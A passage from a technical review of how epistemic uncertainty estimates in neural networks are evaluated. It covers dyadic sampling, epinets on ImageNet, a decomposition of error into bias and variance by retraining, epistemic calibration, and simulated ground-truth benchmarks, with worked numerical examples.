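As a compromise, Osband and colleagues use dyadic sampling, which picks two random inputs and fills the batch with ten random draws from that pair. Only 0.2% of batches then contain just one of the two inputs. The method identified the best model in high-dimensional simulations, and rankings on simulated data predicted rankings on real datasets. Osband and colleagues call the method a heuristic and concede that someone could design a model that does well on it and badly on large batches. A follow-up, *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), uses the same method.

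Some methods can't be evaluated with joint scoring, which requires a model that can express a joint distribution over the labels of different inputs (*Experts Don't Cheat*, 2024). A Mahalanobis distance, for example, gives no label probabilities.

### Epinets and the trouble with repeated images

Large ensembles take a lot of compute, so Osband and colleagues designed an alternative that needs less, the epinet. An epinet is a small network attached to a large one. It takes the large network's internal features and a random vector as input, and the model's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs. Each random vector gives a different prediction, so drawing many vectors imitates a large ensemble. An epinet also includes a prior function.

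For ImageNet, "Epistemic Neural Networks" trained 100 copies of ResNet-50 and combined them into ensembles of up to 100. It also attached epinets to trained ResNets without changing the ResNets' weights. Adding an epinet hardly changed accuracy or single-label loss. Joint loss, measured by dyadic sampling, was far better than the 100-network ensemble's, even though a ResNet with its epinet had fewer parameters than two ResNets. SNGP couldn't match an ensemble of ten, even after tuning.

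The ImageNet result is weaker evidence about epistemic uncertainty than it seems, because ImageNet has only one label per image. When dyadic sampling repeats an image, it repeats the label too, so the image appears to fully determine the label. The test therefore favors models that treat all their uncertainty as epistemic.

Suppose a photograph shows a keyboard and a mug, people would choose each label half the time, and the dataset labels it "keyboard". If the photograph appears five times in a batch, a model that correctly treats the label as random has a joint log loss of 5 × 0.693 = 3.47, while a model that wrongly treats it as fixed but unknown has a loss of 0.693.

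Osband and colleagues recognize that a "cheating" model could exploit the repeated images. They reran the test with random crops and flips of each image and got similar results. But each altered copy keeps the original's label, so the test still favours fixed labels. They could reply that identical images in such benchmarks almost always get the same label, but this is less convincing for ImageNet, where many photographs show several objects. The epinet's results on the Neural Testbed are better evidence, because the simulation draws a new label every time. The epinet beat an ensemble of 100 networks there too.

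### Retraining to separate the sources of error

Joint scores rate a model's beliefs as a whole. They don't show which part of its ignorance a method leaves out. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, address this by extending the reference distribution that Jürgens and colleagues used on evidential networks. For a numerical prediction scored by squared error, they split the expected error at an input into four parts:

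expected error = noise + bias² + data variance + procedural variance.

Noise is the aleatoric part, and the other three add up to the average regret. Bias is the distance between the truth and the average prediction over all training sets and random seeds. Data variance measures how much predictions, averaged over seeds, change with the training set. Procedural variance measures how much predictions change when only the seed changes, which alters the starting weights and the order of the data.

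Here is an invented case with a true value of 10.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set A | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Training set B | 8 | 10 | 9 |

The overall average is 8, so the squared bias is 4. The data variance is the variance of the two row averages, 7 and 9, which is 1. The procedural variance is the variance within each row, which is also 1. These add up to 6, which equals the average squared distance of the four predictions from 10.

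With set A, the members of a deep ensemble predict 6 and 8, so the ensemble reports a variance of 1 out of a possible 6. In this example, that 1 is procedural variance, which the ensemble has already removed from its own error by averaging its members' predictions. The remaining 5 comes from bias and from the choice of training set, and the spread of the predictions measures neither.

Bias also distorts the aleatoric estimate. Many regression networks output a mean and a noise variance, and training pushes the variance toward the true noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. If the true noise variance is 1 and the predicted mean is off by 2, the network will output a variance of about 5.

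Jiménez and colleagues used a simulated curve that oscillates quickly with little noise on the left and is smooth with heavy noise on the right. They drew 20 training sets and trained ten networks on each. On the left, a deep ensemble missed the oscillations, but its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low and its estimate of noise was far too high. With more data, its epistemic uncertainty there fell further, but the noise estimate was not corrected.

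The test on a real problem used 1.2 million New York taxi rides, and the task was to predict how long a ride lasts. Five networks were trained on each of 100 separate subsets of the rides, 500 networks in all. The total variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural and 0.0033 came from the data. The next table gives each method's reported epistemic variance as a multiple of the reference variance, so a perfect match would be 1.

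| Method | Simulated curve, 100 points | Taxi rides |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.07 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Variational inference | 1.9 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian process | 0.20 | 4.9 |
| Laplace approximation | 103 | 1.06 |
| HMC | 52 | 8.9 |

On the taxi rides, the deep ensemble's estimate of 0.0083 was close to the procedural part of the uncertainty but well below the total. The bootstrap ensemble did no better, although it trains each member on a random 60% of the data and so should capture some data variance. The Laplace approximation looks very accurate on the taxi rides but wildly inaccurate on the curve. These results are averages over all test inputs, so large overestimates and underestimates could cancel out and still give a ratio near 1.

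None of the reported variances includes bias, which can't be measured from the spread of predictions without knowing the truth. On the simulated curve with 100 points, the deep ensemble's bias averaged 0.147, so its average squared bias was at least 0.022, three times its reported variance.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend that people who propose a method say which parts of epistemic uncertainty it captures, and that users in risky settings check for bias separately and treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. Treating estimates as lower bounds suits deep ensembles and dropout, but not HMC or the Laplace approximation, whose variances were sometimes many times the reference. Jiménez and colleagues attribute these high variances to models that had failed to learn the underlying function.

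The method requires training hundreds of networks to evaluate one architecture on one dataset. Splitting the data also changes the uncertainty being measured. Each taxi network saw only 1% of the rides, so the reference describes networks trained on 12,067 rides. Networks trained on the full dataset would presumably vary much less. For a simple average, the variance would be a hundred times smaller. Splitting ImageNet into 100 parts would leave about a dozen images per class in each part, too few to train the classifiers people want to evaluate. Overlapping samples avoid this loss of training data, but the networks may then be too similar, as with bootstrap distillation.

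### Whether a model can be trusted locally

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) offers a partial defence of second-order models. Hoarau groups inputs for which an ensemble gives the same set of predictions, and calls the ensemble epistemically calibrated if the share of positive labels in every group equals the group's average prediction. Ordinary calibration is a weaker condition because it pools all inputs with the same average prediction, however much the individual predictions differ.

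Suppose an ensemble's average prediction is 0.7 for each of two equally large groups of inputs, and its members agree on the first group but disagree on the second. If 90% of the labels are positive in the first group and 50% in the second, the overall share of positive labels is 70%, so the ensemble passes the ordinary test but fails Hoarau's test in both groups.

Hoarau proves that in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread adds no information about the label beyond what the average provides. The spread therefore can't encode bias, which agrees with Jiménez and colleagues. Hoarau argues that such models can still be trusted "locally", even if nobody can estimate their full epistemic uncertainty.

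"Locally" here means on average over a group of inputs. Suppose two inputs have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the model's predictions average 0.7 for each. Together the two inputs could pass the test, although the model is off by 0.2 on both. Jiménez and colleagues count that error as bias. The papers don't contradict each other, but Hoarau's guarantee is of little help to someone who cares about a particular input.

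There is a more serious limit. Hoarau restates the criterion in terms of variance: the variance of the members' predictions should equal their average squared distance from r, the observed share of positive labels. This sounds like a test of whether the spread has the right size. But the proof uses the identity

average squared distance from r = variance + (average prediction − r)².

The variance cancels, leaving only the requirement that the average prediction equals r. Suppose 70% of the labels in a group are positive. An ensemble that predicts 0.6 and 0.8 passes, since both quantities are 0.01. If it predicts 0.4 and 1 instead, both are 0.09 and it still passes. A single well-calibrated network with no spread also passes. The criterion can reveal that the average is wrong for some patterns of disagreement, but not whether the amount of disagreement is right.

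This may be why dropout, which was no better than a single network at joint prediction, did well in Hoarau's experiments on CIFAR-10. DropConnect, a variant that switches off individual connections, also did well. Random forests did worst among the methods the criterion was designed for. Bayesian logistic regression was nearly perfect on a toy problem that matched its assumptions, but second worst on CIFAR-10.

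The experiments cover only two-class problems, and the measurement gets harder as ensembles grow. With ten members, dividing each member's predictions into ten intervals would create ten billion groups, nearly all of them empty. Hoarau instead clustered similar sets of predictions into 100 groups.

### Simulations closer to real data

*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) uses more realistic data than points in a plane labelled by a random network. Its images come from generators based on ImageNet and on AFHQ, a collection of animal faces. The generators are flows, a kind of model that can compute the probability of any image it produces, so the exact label probabilities are known. With the noise removed, epistemic error followed a power law even where the total loss appeared flat.

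Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, keep the inputs real and simulate only the outputs. They took 13 public datasets of tabular data and generated the outputs from functions drawn from a known prior. Since they know the prior and the noise, they can work out which functions remain plausible after training. They define true epistemic uncertainty as the model's average regret over those functions. Under squared error, this is

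posterior variance + (model's prediction − posterior mean)².

If the exact posterior at an input has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the model predicts 6.4, the epistemic uncertainty is the posterior variance (0.09) plus the squared difference between the prediction and the posterior mean (0.16), or 0.25. A method that reported the posterior variance exactly would understate the total by more than half.

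Unlike the target obtained by retraining, this one depends only on the training set the model saw, so it is closer to what a user of that model wants to know.

Of the 17 methods they tested, SNGP and a related Gaussian process method came closest to the true uncertainty. Most of the others tracked the posterior variance better than the full uncertainty, and so missed the model's bias. Jiménez and colleagues had found the same problem by retraining.

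The true uncertainty in these tests still depends on the prior that generated the functions. As the sine-wave example showed, different priors can justify very different uncertainty after the same observations. Wizgall and colleagues therefore use three families of prior: Gaussian processes, tree ensembles and Bayesian neural networks. The prior for a real dataset is unknown, so anyone who uses these results to choose a method has to judge which simulated functions most resemble their own problem.
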